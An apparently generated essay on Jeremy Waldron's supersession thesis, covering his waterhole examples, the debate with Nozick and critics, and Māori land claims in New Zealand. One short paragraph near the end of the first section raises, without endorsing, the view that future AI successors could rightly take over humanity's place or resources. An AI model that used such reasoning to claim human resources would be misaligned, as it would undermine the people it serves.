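# The supersession thesis: a limit on returning what was taken, or a license to take anew?

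## What the supersession thesis claims

The supersession thesis is the view in political philosophy that a situation that began in injustice, such as settlers' possession of land they took by force or fraud, can stop being unjust because the circumstances that bear on justice have changed. The people who lost the land may then have no right to get it back, although the original taking was and remains wrong. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the thesis its name and its standard defence. Most of the debate since then has concerned indigenous peoples, whose claims to land the thesis seems to threaten. But the premise from which Waldron derives it applies to everyone who holds anything, including lawful owners. This raises the question of whether the thesis only limits what people can reclaim, or whether the same reasoning could also justify taking things from those who hold them now.

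### Where it came from

Waldron developed the thesis in response to indigenous land claims in New Zealand, Australia and North America. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) calls himself a child of settlement, descended from English and Irish migrants to New Zealand's South Island, and says this background surely affects his scepticism about the moral importance of who was where first. He argued in particular against reversion, the idea that titles and powers of government which colonists seized in the nineteenth century should simply return to their original possessors, who would then set the terms on which everybody else uses the land. Some advocates of indigenous claims defend reversion as a way to stop a continuing wrong, rather than as payment for a past one, because they hold that the original owners never lost their entitlement. They thus assume that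 whoever was entitled to the land just before it was taken would still be entitled to it today if it had not been taken. Waldron denies that one can assume this.

Drafts of Waldron's argument circulated in 1990, according to Waldron's *Supersession* (2022), a reply to seven critics. The argument first appeared in print in *Historic Injustice* (Waldron 1992), a chapter in a collection on justice and ethics in New Zealand society. Most philosophers cite the version in "Superseding Historic Injustice", an article published the same year in the journal *Ethics*. Waldron published a further article in 2002, and the 2004 paper extended the discussion to Israel and the Palestinians. David Lyons had already reached a similar view of original land rights in 1977, as Meyer (2004) points out in *Historical Injustice and the Right of Return*.

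Waldron begins the 2002 article, reprinted in a collection on historical injustice (Waldron 2004), with Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that everyone has a right to approach other peoples and offer them trade, but no right to settle where others already live. He was less clear about what should happen once newcomers had settled there anyway, and Waldron takes up that situation.

### An injustice that stops being one

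Waldron states the thesis by comparing two situations. In S1, which he sets in 1860 as an example, wrongful acts have left an indigenous people without resources to which it is entitled. The deprivation lasts a long time, and meanwhile circumstances change drastically. In the resulting situation, S2, the resources are still in the same hands, but judging by the needs, claims and deserts of the people now there, nobody, including the descendants of those who lost the land, lacks anything to which they are entitled. Waldron adds that the descendants may suffer injustice in S2 after all, but that it can then be understood and corrected without mentioning 1860.

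Supersession depends on a change in something that a theory of justice already treats as relevant, such as how many people there are, how scarce the resource is, where else people could go, or what they have come to depend on. The passage of time does not itself supersede an injustice, and a flood can bring a relevant change overnight. Changes can also make the original injustice worse, so Waldron claims only that supersession is possible, not that it is inevitable. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, takes the thesis to apply most plausibly to wrongs that are generations old, because settlers need time to build their lives around a piece of land. That is right where the relevant change is attachment, but not where it is sudden scarcity, which could catch a present holder by surprise.

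Waldron also claims that in S2 the possession itself is no longer wrongful, which is stronger than saying that the remedy has changed. A court might let a thief's heirs keep a house and pay for it because eviction would be cruel, but their possession would still be wrongful. In S2 the possession needs no remedy, though the victims may still have a claim because of the original act.

Restitution is the return of the very thing taken, while compensation is payment or some other benefit for a wrong or a loss. In Lambrecht's example, a thief who keeps a stolen bicycle for a month owes the bicycle and the owner's bus fares, while a thief who wrecks it can no longer return it but still owes money and an apology. Harrison (2021) argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that Waldron's early work did not distinguish restitution from reparation, Harrison's term for redress that the wrongdoer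 owes to the victim. Changed circumstances may rule out handing back land that others now need to survive, but they hardly ever rule out all other redress, such as payments, reserved places in government and apologies. Harrison's objection looks sound to the extent that the 1992 article used the word "reparation" throughout, and Waldron has since accepted its substance. He now confines supersession to restitution and allows that material compensation for the original wrong can remain due. The remaining dispute is therefore about who may hold and use the thing that was taken.

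### The premise and the rival theory

The thesis rests on a more general premise, circumstance-sensitivity, which holds that what a person is entitled to depends partly on present conditions. An entitlement here is a moral right to hold and use something and to exclude others from it. Meyer explains one ground for the premise, which is that Waldron bases entitlement to land on the part the land plays in people's plans and ways of life. If that part shrinks, for instance because the owners have long lived elsewhere, the right may weaken. Scarcity is another ground, since a group that reserved a waterhole for itself when water was plentiful may have to open it to others in a drought. Both grounds apply even to an owner whose title involves no injustice, and Waldron uses such an owner to introduce the premise before he concludes that a wrongful holding may become rightful.

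On the rival view, ownership depends on how people came to hold things. The best-known version is the historical entitlement theory in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). For Nozick, a holding is just if the holder justly acquired something unowned or received it by gift, sale or another just transfer from someone entitled to it. If someone broke these rules, a principle of rectification requires repair, measured by what would have happened without the breach. Other people's needs count only through a proviso, adapted from John Locke, against holdings that leave others worse off. Nozick expected this proviso to affect existing owners only in extreme cases. Otherwise, an entitlement lasts until its owner transfers it or gives it up, so neither theft nor the passage of time ends it.

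For this reason, Nozick's theory tends to support indigenous claimants, as well as any present holder with a clean title. It gives less support to holders whose titles go back to a wrong. In a passage that Waldron quotes, Nozick warned that without a full account of rectification, nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it was clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme.

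Waldron argues against permanent entitlements from the premise that whether a group may justly reserve a resource for itself depends on circumstances, such as whether enough remains for others. An incursion on that resource is unjust because it violates a just possession, so its injustice depends on circumstances too. The intruder goes on holding the resource year after year, and whether this is unjust depends on the conditions at the time, so the answer may change if conditions change enough. Waldron concludes that anyone who denies that supersession is possible would have to make their theory of entitlement "utterly impervious" to the circumstances in which people acquire things and withhold them from others.

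A follower of Nozick might reply that circumstances determine who becomes the owner, but that the title is fixed from then on. This is consistent, but it lets an owner who reserved water in a wet decade turn away neighbours dying of thirst in a dry one, and Nozick's own proviso suggests that he would not have gone so far. Once a theory makes an exception for the dying, circumstances matter after acquisition as well as during it, and the remaining disagreement is about how much they matter. Harrison criticises what Waldron infers but finds this central claim straightforwardly true.

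Still, the argument proves little about any actual case. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton concludes that Waldron shows only that distributions produced by unjust acts may become just in certain limited circumstances, and he doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. Meyer notes that the argument rests on a hypothetical case of people in extreme need that they did nothing to cause. Applying it to an actual case requires a theory of justice that identifies which changes in circumstances matter, and evidence that those changes have happened. Waldron himself ended the 2004 paper by saying he was "far from adamant" that his analysis was correct.

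### A thesis and an attitude

The political philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore separate the bare thesis, that events can overtake an injustice, from a wider view that Waldron attaches to it, that justice should be concerned mainly with the people and resources that exist now. Waldron calls this wider view the spirit of the thesis. Borrowing Kant's language, he says that people who find themselves unavoidably side by side must share what surrounds them as though they were a new community, even if some of them are there because of an injustice. One can accept the bare thesis and reject the wider view. Someone who gives old claims great weight, and lets them yield only to grave present need, still believes that supersession is possible. Waldron also treats supersession as a matter of degree, so a claim does not have to vanish all at once.

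If only the bare thesis is true, a present holder's clean title may keep most of its force, and a newcomer's need would have to be serious to outweigh it. If justice depends mainly on present circumstances, the title counts for less from the start, and the newcomer has a claim to a share more or less on arrival. Waldron does not fully accept this second view, because he leaves some room for desert and Lockean entitlements. His principle about people who are side by side also takes their proximity as given, so it does not imply that anyone may create that proximity in order to benefit from the principle. Kant, who denied a right to settle on occupied land, plainly rejected that inference.

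### Four effects and two readings

A change of circumstances might do any of four things to a holding.

| Effect | What changes | Does it presuppose a past wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat a claim to return | The former owner can no longer demand the thing back | Yes |
| Ratify a past taking | The present holder gains a right to what someone once took wrongfully | Yes |
| Oblige a holder to share | The present holder must admit others but keeps the resource | No |
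| Authorize a new taking | Others may remove the resource, or part of it, without the holder's consent | No |

The claims in different rows are easy to confuse. Defeating a claim to return does not by itself make the present holder an owner, since perhaps nobody has an exclusive right any more. The intruders in Waldron's waterhole example gain a right to use the water alongside its first owners, which is less than ownership. A duty to share does not obviously give those in need a right to take what they need.

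Harrison takes that last step in one of his examples. Three groups of explorers crash on a small planet, and each claims a bundle of resources sufficient for itself. Much later, a natural disaster destroys one group's bundle. Its members will die unless they take part of a neighbour's, so they take it without consent. Harrison judges that they may, and that the neighbours would act unjustly by trying to keep them out. Nobody has committed an earlier wrong, so there is no injustice to supersede, and the general premise applies directly against a lawful holder. But the conditions are narrow. Nobody could have foreseen or avoided the disaster, the third group's bundle is out of reach, and the neighbours survive the loss, although both groups fall from flourishing to bare subsistence. One could describe the takers as collecting what the neighbours already had a duty to share.

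On what may be called the limit reading, supersession defeats claims to restitution but never justifies a new taking. Its defenders can accept that owners must sometimes share, so long as nobody infers a general permission to take. On the license reading, the changes of circumstance that defeat an old owner's claim can also justify taking from a present holder. Waldron seems to side with the limit reading when he writes that if an act now in prospect would be unjust, the thesis recommends only that nobody carry it out, whatever its results might look like decades later. That answers people who hope time will excuse them, but not people who say circumstances have already changed, so that the taking would not be unjust even now. The latter can cite Waldron's own remark that a distribution that was just in 1860 may be unjust in 2003.

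Calling a distribution unjust does not settle who may change it, by what procedure, how much they may take, or what they owe the holder afterwards. Anyone who reads the thesis as a license to take anew has to answer these questions. If the thesis is instead read as a limit on returning what was taken, its defenders have to explain why a premise that makes every entitlement conditional should count only against people who want something back.

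Some people think that AI successors, meaning possible future AI systems with moral standing, could rightly take over humanity's place or resources. If the license reading is correct, a change of circumstances might give such systems a claim against humanity even though humanity took nothing from them.

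## Waldron's waterholes: when an owner must share

Waldron explains the supersession thesis with a model. Several groups on a large plain have each taken possession of a waterhole, and in an ordinary year there are enough waterholes for everyone. Each group may draw from its own without asking permission, and may tell its neighbours to use theirs. Waldron adds a drought and works through three scenarios. In one, the group with the last working waterhole has done nothing wrong and nobody has wronged it. In the other two, its neighbours forced their way in before the drought.

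Waldron gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Two groups, F and G, have 50 members each. A person needs one unit of water a day to stay alive, and each group's waterhole yields 120 units a day. In an ordinary year, each group drinks 50 units a day and has 70 left for washing, animals and gardens.

### A blameless owner in a drought

One year all the waterholes in the east of the plain dry up except G's. Waldron judges that G is no longer entitled to keep F out, even though G acquired its waterhole legitimately. G's members may also have to stop using the water as casually as before and work out a rationing scheme that meets the needs of everyone in the east.

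This assumes that F has no other way to get water. Waldron's plain also has a working waterhole in the west, which belongs to a third group, E, and he does not say at this point whether F could reach it. If F could, it would be less clear why G should have to take everybody in. Later in the article he makes the assumption explicit when he says that the key change is the presence of people who have no practicable choice but to stay and live off the resource.

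With 120 units and 100 people, everyone can drink and 20 units remain. G has to give up 50 of the 70 units it used for other things. Waldron does not say who should get the remaining 20. If F has a claim only to what it needs to survive, G keeps them and has 70 units while F has 50. If the two groups should divide the water as though they were a new community, an approach Waldron calls the spirit of the thesis, each gets 60. The drought alone gives F a claim to 50 units and no more, because F's only argument is that its members will otherwise die.

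Suppose the drought also cuts the yield of G's waterhole to 80 units. If nobody can live on less than one unit, an equal ration of 0.8 units each would kill all 100 people. G could instead drink first and pass on the remaining 30 units, or everyone could draw lots for 80 full rations. Either way 80 people would live, but about ten members of G would be expected to die under the lottery, and none would die if G drank first.

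If 500 people arrive instead of 50, the waterhole has enough water for only 120 of the 550 people there, even at its old yield. If G drinks first, 70 newcomers survive and 430 die. If a lottery decides who drinks, only about 11 of G's 50 members would survive on average.

| Arrivals and daily yield | Equal ration per person | Survivors if G drinks first | Expected survivors in G under a lottery |
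|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 120 units | 1.2 units | 50 in G, 50 others | No lottery needed |
| 50 people, 80 units | 0.8 units | 50 in G, 30 others | 40 |
| 500 people, 120 units | 0.22 units | 50 in G, 70 others | 11 |

If the waterhole yields Y units and N people arrive, rationing can keep everyone alive only if Y is at least 50 + N. G can give away Y − 50 units without losing any of its own members. Up to that limit, G plausibly owes the newcomers whatever they need to survive, which is 50 units in the first row, 30 in the second and 70 in the third, since otherwise it would be watering gardens while people nearby died of thirst. Waldron's example does not settle whether G's members must also risk their own lives, because his rationing scheme meets everybody's needs. The owners in Harrison's example of the stranded explorers survive too. If a group had to enter the lottery with 500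 newcomers, it would in effect have lost its waterhole, even if everyone still called it the owner.

### What the owner loses and keeps

The claim that the supersession thesis never affects blameless present holders is therefore too strong. By definition, this scenario is not an instance of the thesis, since nobody has committed an injustice for the drought to supersede. But Waldron derives the thesis from the same premise that obliges G to open its waterhole. Settlers who rely on the thesis to resist returning land must accept that changed circumstances could oblige them to share it, and so must owners with clean titles.

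G still loses only some of its rights as owner. An owner normally has the right to use a thing, keep others away from it, decide how they may use it, and sell it or give it away. G loses the right to keep out people who would otherwise die, and the freedom to use the water without regard to them. It may still drink, and it may still turn away members of E, who have water of their own. It also seems to keep a good deal of control, since Waldron has G's members draw up the rationing scheme. F gains a claim to water, but not ownership of a waterhole that it could sell, pass on to its children or order G to leave.

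Waldron doesn't say what F may do if G refuses to share. If F may help itself without consent, as Harrison's explorers may, and this permission rests on G's duty to share, then F may take only the 50 units that G owes it. If F took 80, G would have only 40 left for 50 people, and F would be committing the kind of wrong that it accuses G of.

Harrison also concludes that F would owe G no reparation, because a person can harm someone without wronging them. His example is a careful driver who hits a jaywalker sprinting into traffic. Lambrecht makes the same distinction with the example of stepping on someone's foot to save a child's life. F may still owe G something other than reparation. Once the rains return and F again has 70 units to spare each day, G could reasonably ask F to make up some of what G gave. This is consistent with Harrison's view, since he allows that compensation can make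 good a loss for which nobody is to blame. G might have a similar complaint against E, which also has water to spare but gives up none because it lives too far away.

The number of units also leaves out some of what G could lose. Harrison counts a group as surviving if its members stay alive, but notes that many indigenous groups regard particular lands as part of their identity. If G's customs depended on keeping strangers away from the water, admitting 50 people could end G's way of life even if nobody died. Harrison leaves open how justice should weigh that loss against the lives of the people asking for water. It seems hard to defend letting them die for the sake of a custom, but the loss gives G a strong claim to influence how long the newcomers stay and on what terms.

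### Nozick's desert waterhole

Nozick defends historical entitlement, but he does not take G's side. He also uses a waterhole example, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, to explain the Lockean proviso, the condition that private holdings are legitimate only if others have enough left or do not end up worse off. Under the proviso, nobody may appropriate the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. Someone who owns one waterhole among several may not do so either if all the others happen to dry up. He is not at fault, and he satisfied the proviso when he acquired the waterhole, but the proviso now limits what he may do with his property.

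Waldron and Nozick thus agree that a drought can restrict a blameless owner. This makes the conclusion more secure, because people can accept it without sharing Waldron's wider views about justice. But the two have different reasons, and in some cases the difference matters.

Nozick compares F's position with the position it would be in if nobody had appropriated the waterhole. F could then have drunk from it, so G makes F worse off by keeping it out. Waldron considers whether F needs the water and whether it could get water elsewhere. Nozick adds in a footnote that the case would be different if the owner's precautions had kept the waterhole from drying up. Suppose G's waterhole still has water only because G spent years digging it deeper. Nobody would have water there without G's work, so on Nozick's view G's ownership does not make F worse off. On Waldron's view G would presumably still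 have to let F's members drink, because they are just as thirsty and the water is just as near.

Waldron's approach is more plausible when people are dying. It would be strange if G's hard work were a reason to deny them water they could otherwise have had. But once everyone has enough to survive, G's work should count for something, for instance in deciding who gets the 20 units left over. Someone who created a resource, or kept it from disappearing, has a stronger case for refusing to share it equally than someone who merely found it first.

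The two also differ about how much the owner has to give. Nozick says the owner may not charge whatever he likes, which suggests that he may still charge a reasonable price. Waldron has G ration the water by need and does not mention payment. Nozick also denies that the emergency overrides a right to withhold the water. He thinks an overridden right leaves a trace. In his view, owning the waterhole never included that right in these conditions, so the owner has lost nothing that anyone must compensate him for.

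### Raiders who were there first

In Waldron's next scenario, the members of F act before the drought, while water is plentiful. Out of greed, they use violence to make G share its waterhole, but they refuse to share their own. Suppose F takes 60 of G's 120 units each day and keeps all 120 of its own. G still has 60 units for 50 people, so nobody goes thirsty, but F is clearly acting unjustly.

Then every waterhole in the east except G's dries up. F goes on taking the same 60 units, but Waldron concludes that its use of the waterhole is no longer an injustice. Even without the raids, F's members would have come to G at the start of the drought, and G would have had to let them in. If G now expelled them for having arrived too early, it would have to readmit them the next day.

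The drought does not excuse the raids. If they went on for a year before it began, F took 21,900 units to which it had no right, and G may still have a claim for them. Harrison and Lambrecht disagree about what such a claim rests on. Harrison ties reparation to an injury, so on that view F would owe nothing if it had taken only water that would have drained away into the sand. Lambrecht ties the claim to the wrong, and uses an example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a man sleeps in an absent owner's bed and the owner never finds out. The disagreement makes no difference here, because the raids injured G by leaving it with ten units a day for its animals and gardens instead of 70.

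### When the raid is the reason they have nowhere to go

So far the drought has had nothing to do with what F did. In Waldron's last scenario, F settles beside G's waterhole, which is partly why its members later have no alternative. They might have been able to reach the waterholes in the west from their old home when their own failed, but the journey from G's waterhole is too long. Waldron argues that G must still share with them, at least until they can practicably move elsewhere.

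One could object that F's members brought this on themselves. Waldron grants, for the sake of argument, that people who behave unjustly may deserve less. But many of F's infant children would die on the way west, and they are no less deserving because their parents' wrongdoing brought them to G's waterhole. He concludes that circumstances can supersede an injustice even when the injustice produced them.

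The argument works well for the children and less well for the adults. Suppose that 20 of F's 50 members are infants. While the waterhole yields 120 units, this hardly matters, because there is enough for everyone and death by thirst is far too harsh a punishment for raiding a waterhole. The infants also need adults to look after them. But if the yield falls to 80, G and the infants will need 70 of those units, leaving ten for F's 30 adults. G's members could then fairly object to a lottery that gave the raiders the same chance as the people they raided. They could not make that objection to the infants, who are no more to blame for the raid than G's own infants are.

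This also shows that a group's claim may combine quite different individual claims. G may owe water to everyone at the waterhole while there is enough, and only to some of them when there is not. Asking whether "F" is entitled to share obscures these differences, more so as the raiders die and people born there make up more of the group.

### How much of the old claim survives

The political philosopher Julio Montero objects that Waldron's example does not support Waldron's conclusions. F's need may entitle it to use G's waterhole, but it does not make the waterhole F's property. F may owe compensation, and may have to move if it can later meet its needs elsewhere. As Lambrecht summarises the position, supersession applies only where people would otherwise lack the minimum that justice requires. In the illustration the minimum is 50 units, and G keeps its title to the rest.

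This is hardly an objection to the waterholes example itself, because Waldron claims only that F may share. It has more force if someone uses the example to show that the descendants of settlers now own their farms and may keep the original owners out. Thirst explains why people may drink, but not why they may put up a fence or sell the land. Waldron needs something beyond the drought to justify ownership as well as use, such as the attachments that people form to a place when they build their lives around it.

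Meyer and Waligore have introduced terms for what may remain of G's claim. In *partial supersession*, part of the old claim stays in force and affects how the groups share. G might get the 20 spare units, for example, or have the final say over the rationing scheme. In *full supersession*, none of the old claim remains. They also distinguish *dormant supersession*, which lasts only as long as the new circumstances do, from *final supersession*, which is permanent. If supersession is dormant, F must leave when a new waterhole appears. Supersession might become final if people grew so attached to the place over generations that it would be wrong to expel them.

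These distinctions are independent. F might have an equal share of the water while the drought lasts and no claim afterwards, or it might have a permanent right to stay on terms that favour G. Waldron allows for the first possibility when he requires G to share only until F can practicably go elsewhere.

Meyer and Waligore are concerned with past injustices, but a blameless owner has the same interest in how long the arrangement lasts. If G admits F during a drought of one summer, G should regain its right to keep others out when the drought ends. If the drought lasts for sixty years, the grandchildren of F's members will have known no other home, and it may be wrong to make them leave. G would then have permanently lost exclusive control of its waterhole, although it did its duty and nobody robbed it. Agreeing at the outset when F will go home might help, because F's members would have less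 reason to build their lives around the place. But the agreement could not bind their grandchildren in the same way, because the grandchildren never agreed to it.

In his 2022 reply to critics, Waldron accepts that supersession is a matter of degree and treats the waterholes as a case at one end of the scale. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev had accused him of assuming that an injustice is either superseded or not. Waldron answers that whether any supersession has occurred may be a yes-or-no question, but its extent can vary. But he rejects the idea that the intruders' rights must always be discounted, even after something like full supersession. Critics such as Montero seem to him to want this discount either because the intruders took the resource wrongfully or because somebody else owned it first.

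Waldron is right that the discount cannot be universal. Full supersession leaves nothing of the old claim, so it would be impossible by definition if every case required a discount. And if the waterhole yielded 100 units for 100 people, someone would die under any discount. But neither point shows how often supersession is full, or what should happen to the 20 spare units when the yield is 120.

There are two separate grounds for a discount. F's wrongful taking of the water is a reason to deny the raiders an equal share, but a poor reason to deny their children one. G's earlier ownership of the waterhole is independent of F's conduct, so G could also appeal to it against neighbours who had never raided anyone. If G may keep the 20 spare units when blameless neighbours arrive in the drought, it would be odd if it had to divide them with raiders. So Waldron can give the raiders or their descendants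 60 units only if he would also give 60 to the blameless neighbours. Giving the neighbours that much requires the wider view that justice is mainly about dividing what there is among the people who are there, because their need alone does not justify an equal share.

A debt can also look like a discount at first. Suppose that F is entitled to 60 units a day but owes G the 21,900 units it took in the year before the drought. F's members need 50 units a day to live, so F can return ten a day and clear the debt in six years. Until then F lives on the same 50 units it would get under a discount, but afterwards it has its full share. Waldron can accept this arrangement, since he allows compensation for the original wrong, but he cannot accept that F should have to give up part of its share forever.

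### A neighbour who would use the water better

None of Waldron's scenarios depends on what people do with the water beyond drinking it. A fourth scenario, which is not his, tests whether other uses could matter. There is no drought, and F's own wells yield all the water it needs, but F's members are better gardeners. They can grow three baskets of vegetables with each unit of water, while G's members can grow one. With the 70 units that G does not drink, F could grow 210 baskets and G at most 70. If F took those units, G would still have enough to drink. May F take them?

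Nothing in the model supports F. Waldron explains that what counts in the drought is the presence of thirsty people near available water, and that his principles are about distributing water to the thirsty. F's members are not thirsty, and they have water at home. The supersession thesis does not make every circumstance relevant, so F cannot establish a claim just by pointing out that skill is a circumstance and that entitlements depend on circumstances. F would have to add a principle that resources should go to whoever can produce most with them, and its claim would then rest on that principle rather than on the thesis. If F had always been the better gardener, the principle would have given it a claim to G's water from the first day, without any change in circumstances.

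The Lockean proviso does not help F either. F could say that if nobody owned G's waterhole, F would be free to water its gardens there. But on a plain where nobody owned any water, everyone else would be free to use F's wells too. Compared with that, the whole arrangement gives F no obvious reason to complain. Nozick argues that appropriation need not leave other people worse off, partly because private property can put resources in the hands of those who use them most efficiently. That helps to justify a system in which people may own waterholes, but it gives nobody a right to take one from its owner.

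If F is so much more productive, it can offer to pay for the water. It could give G 100 baskets a day for the 70 units. G would then have 30 baskets more than it could grow itself, and F would keep 110. F needs to take the water without consent only if F does not want to pay or G does not want to sell. G may have reasons for refusing that are unrelated to how much it can grow. Its refusal makes the plain as a whole less productive, but it does not deprive F of anything F needs.

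F has a better case if people elsewhere are starving and its extra vegetables would save them, but the claim then belongs to the starving. G could meet it by renting F the water, hiring F's gardeners, or sending some of the food it already has. F's skill may make it the best group to do the work, and if G refused every way of helping, F might be justified in using the water to feed the starving. But F would not be justified in keeping the water for itself once they had enough to eat.

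Waldron does mention productivity in his article's passage about New Zealand. Among the changes since colonisation, he lists the European technology and methods of farming, mining and fishing that greatly increased what people could get from the land. He mentions them to show that the resources to be distributed are different from those of 1840, and that a much larger population now has to share them. He does not suggest that settlers were entitled to take land from Māori because they would farm it more productively.

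## Māori land in New Zealand: why a return may be refused

Waldron first applied the supersession thesis to land that British colonists had acquired from Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand. Unlike the people dying of thirst in the waterholes example, the colonists came to make a better living, and within a few decades they had most of the land. Waldron therefore needs reasons other than emergency to show that their descendants may stay and keep at least some of what they hold.

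### The treaty and the purchases

Māori chiefs and representatives of the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. As Waldron summarises it, the chiefs gave up sovereignty and a right of pre-emption, and the Crown promised to protect their property, their authority and their way of life. Pre-emption meant that Māori could sell land only to the Crown, even if another buyer would have paid more. Many Māori groups believe that the Crown violated the spirit and often the letter of the treaty in how it acquired land in the 1840s and 1850s. Waldron thinks they are probably right. In the North Island, Māori resistance to settlement led to several years of war, which the British won.

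There was no war in the South Island, where the Crown bought most of the land from one tribe, Ngāi Tahu. The Waitangi Tribunal, which the New Zealand government set up in 1975 to examine grievances under the treaty, reported on these purchases in 1991. According to Waldron, it found that the Crown had bought 34 million acres, more than half the land in the country, for just over £14,750, and had left Ngāi Tahu with 35,000 acres. At 240 pence to the pound, the Crown paid about a tenth of a penny an acre, and the tribe kept roughly one acre for every thousand it gave up. The Tribunal concluded that the British had acted unconscionably and repeatedly breached the treaty.

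These were sales on paper, but the Crown was the only permitted buyer and had promised to protect the sellers. This weakens the objection that a bad bargain is not theft. Waldron does not defend the purchases, and he notes that the findings cast doubt even on the leases of the large sheep farms where his great-grandfather worked as a labourer.

### What has changed since 1840

New Zealand has about twenty times as many people as it had in 1840, and many of them have both Māori and European ancestors. Hill country that nobody used to farm now supports livestock through European farming methods. Most people, Māori and pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) alike, live in cities that did not exist when the chiefs signed the treaty.

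The change that matters most to Waldron's argument is that the settlers' descendants have nowhere else to go. He grants that it may once have been reasonable to expect the colonists to return to Britain, since some nineteenth-century colonies failed and their people went home, but that time has long passed. New Zealanders with a British-born grandparent have a limited right to move to Britain, though he points out that Britain tends to abolish such rights when many people might use them.

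Waldron also thinks the claimants have changed. Land can go back to its original owners only if they still exist in some form. The major tribal groupings, called iwi, still do, but they once organised how their members made a living, for instance by fishing, and members now rely much more on wages and the welfare state. Many descendants live in cities and have little to do with their iwi. Newer urban Māori organisations speak for some of them, and Waldron asks whether these should receive compensation too. That is a good question about who should receive the land or money, but a weak reason for returning nothing. An organisation does not lose its property because its role changes, just as a church still owns its school buildings after it stops running schools.

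Waldron says it "boggles belief" that justice could now require anything like what it required when Europeans first arrived. He concludes from this only that the land should not simply revert to the old titles. He still thinks that Māori can properly demand apologies and that descendants may be due at least symbolic compensation. Christie's *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals* quotes his earlier warning, from 1992, that supersession does not always happen just because it can.

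New Zealand has twenty times as many people as it had in 1840, so it is hard to believe that justice requires a complete return to the landholdings of that year. It is much less obvious that the current holders may keep all of the land.

### What protects the people who live there now

The settlers' descendants have a strong claim to stay in New Zealand, because millions of people need somewhere to live and no other country would take them. But this claim does not extend to any particular farm. A family can live in Christchurch without owning ten thousand acres of Otago, and tenants can stay in their homes when the landlord changes. If Ngāi Tahu had regained the sheep farm where Waldron's great-grandfather worked, he might well have kept his job. Most ways of returning land would leave the former holders with a place to live and a way to earn a living.

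Attachment comes closer to protecting a particular piece of land. Waldron cites the philosopher David Hume, who observed that we grow fond of what we have long used, but "can easily live without possessions, which we never have enjoy'd". The property theorist Margaret Radin argues that some possessions become almost part of the people who own them, and that this can affect who ought to have them. Over several generations, settlers and their descendants come to love a place and build their lives around it, while the people who lost it have had to find another way to live and make their plans around that. Waldron thinks that growing attachment on one side and fading attachment on the other is just the sort of change that can supersede an injustice.

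Waldron argues that attachment must carry some weight even if the holder took the land from someone else, because otherwise it would add nothing to a first occupier's claim either. This does not follow, because a reason may hold only under certain conditions. Promises can bind even though a promise made at gunpoint does not. Similarly, attachment might count only for people who acquired the land innocently. The officials who arranged the purchases could not then appeal to it, but their great-grandchildren could, so Waldron would still reach his conclusion about the people alive today.

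The claim that the old owners' attachment fades is more doubtful. Waldron distinguishes the attachment of people who use a place every day from the longing of people who want it back, even if they organise their lives around a campaign to regain it. But he conceded in 1992 that lost land which remains sacred may be as central to a way of life a hundred years later as it was when it was taken. Sanderson, a member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, quotes this concession in *Against Supersession* (2011) and denies that a people's relationship with a place disappears because others have divided it into private plots. Whether an attachment has faded therefore has to be established for each place, and the answer may differ between a burial ground and a sheep paddock. Where it has faded, part of the reason is that the new holders kept the old owners out.

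Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, argues that Waldron pays too little attention to legitimate expectations, meaning those that have formed over time and that the state has endorsed through its institutions. He thinks these expectations strengthen the case against returning territory. Someone who buys a farm with a state-guaranteed title will borrow money, plant trees and raise children on the assumption that the title is good. Waldron had made a related point, drawing on Jeremy Bentham, who held that the hardship of losing property depends on the expectations that the law has created. Even if the law is wrong to support an unjust possession at first, he says, continuing to support it may eventually become the only right thing to do.

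The Crown, however, created expectations on both sides. Ngāi Tahu had a written promise from 1840 that the Crown would protect their property. If only expectations the state later chose to honour count, the state can weaken a claim by ignoring it for long enough. Landowners' expectations also have limits, since owners know that the government may compulsorily buy their land for a road if it pays them. Legitimate expectations are therefore a strong reason not to make the buyer of a farm bear the cost of the Crown's wrongdoing, but a weaker reason never to move the buyer.

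The political philosopher Anna Stilz defends a right of occupancy. Roughly, people may go on living in a place if they have built their homes, work and relationships around it and their connection to it came about through no fault of their own. The descendants of settlers meet these conditions, and would still meet them if Britain offered them all passports, so occupancy protects them better than need does. But a right to live somewhere does not entitle them to own everything around their homes or to keep Māori from living there too. The right of occupancy also explains much of what was wrong with dispossessing people in the first place.

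Together, these reasons make a convincing case against expelling anyone and a good case against evicting families from their homes and small farms. They give much weaker support to letting an absentee owner keep a large estate, since that owner needs the land least and may hardly ever see it.

### Returning land means taking it from someone

Restitution differs from a new taking because its purpose is to return a thing to someone with an earlier claim, but its effect on the farmer who has to leave is almost the same. In the New Zealand case, Waldron uses changed circumstances only to argue against removing such people. He does not use them to justify the original purchases or to propose that anyone take the land Māori still own, so his use of the thesis here fits the limit reading.

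A twentyfold increase in population should weaken an old land title whether the owners lost the land or kept it. Ngāi Tahu kept so little land that this hardly applies to what they still held. A tribe that had kept half of the South Island might have had to share land with others, and by the same reasoning so might a pākehā family with an enormous estate.

If the supersession thesis is a principle and not only a preference for leaving things as they are, it must apply to current holders as well as to claimants. Waldron's theory allows this, since it leaves open that people may suffer injustice now for reasons unrelated to the past. If many Māori have less land, money or security than justice requires today, they have a claim against those who have too much, without having to prove anything about 1840. A person who appeals to changed circumstances to refuse Ngāi Tahu's claim, and then to the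 sanctity of old titles to refuse a land tax, is defending existing holdings.

The political theorist Burke Hendrix, whose criticism Waldron answered in 2022, argues that English-speaking settler societies come close to this in practice. They generally let history settle who owns what, even when circumstances change, and they tolerate large inequalities as a result. Hendrix accepts that supersession is possible in the abstract. But as long as everyone else relies on historical titles, he thinks indigenous peoples may justly do so too, even if they would prefer different principles. Waldron acknowledges that they often have little choice. Hendrix's argument is persuasive, because it would be unfair to make indigenous claimants the first, and perhaps the only, people whose titles depend on present circumstances.

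New Zealand has avoided most of the conflict between claimants and private owners. Since 1993, the law has barred the Waitangi Tribunal from recommending that private land be returned to Māori or that the Crown acquire it for that purpose, except for some private land that the state used to own. Settlements consist mainly of apologies, money and land that the Crown still holds. The Ngāi Tahu settlement, which became law in 1998, was worth NZ$170 million.

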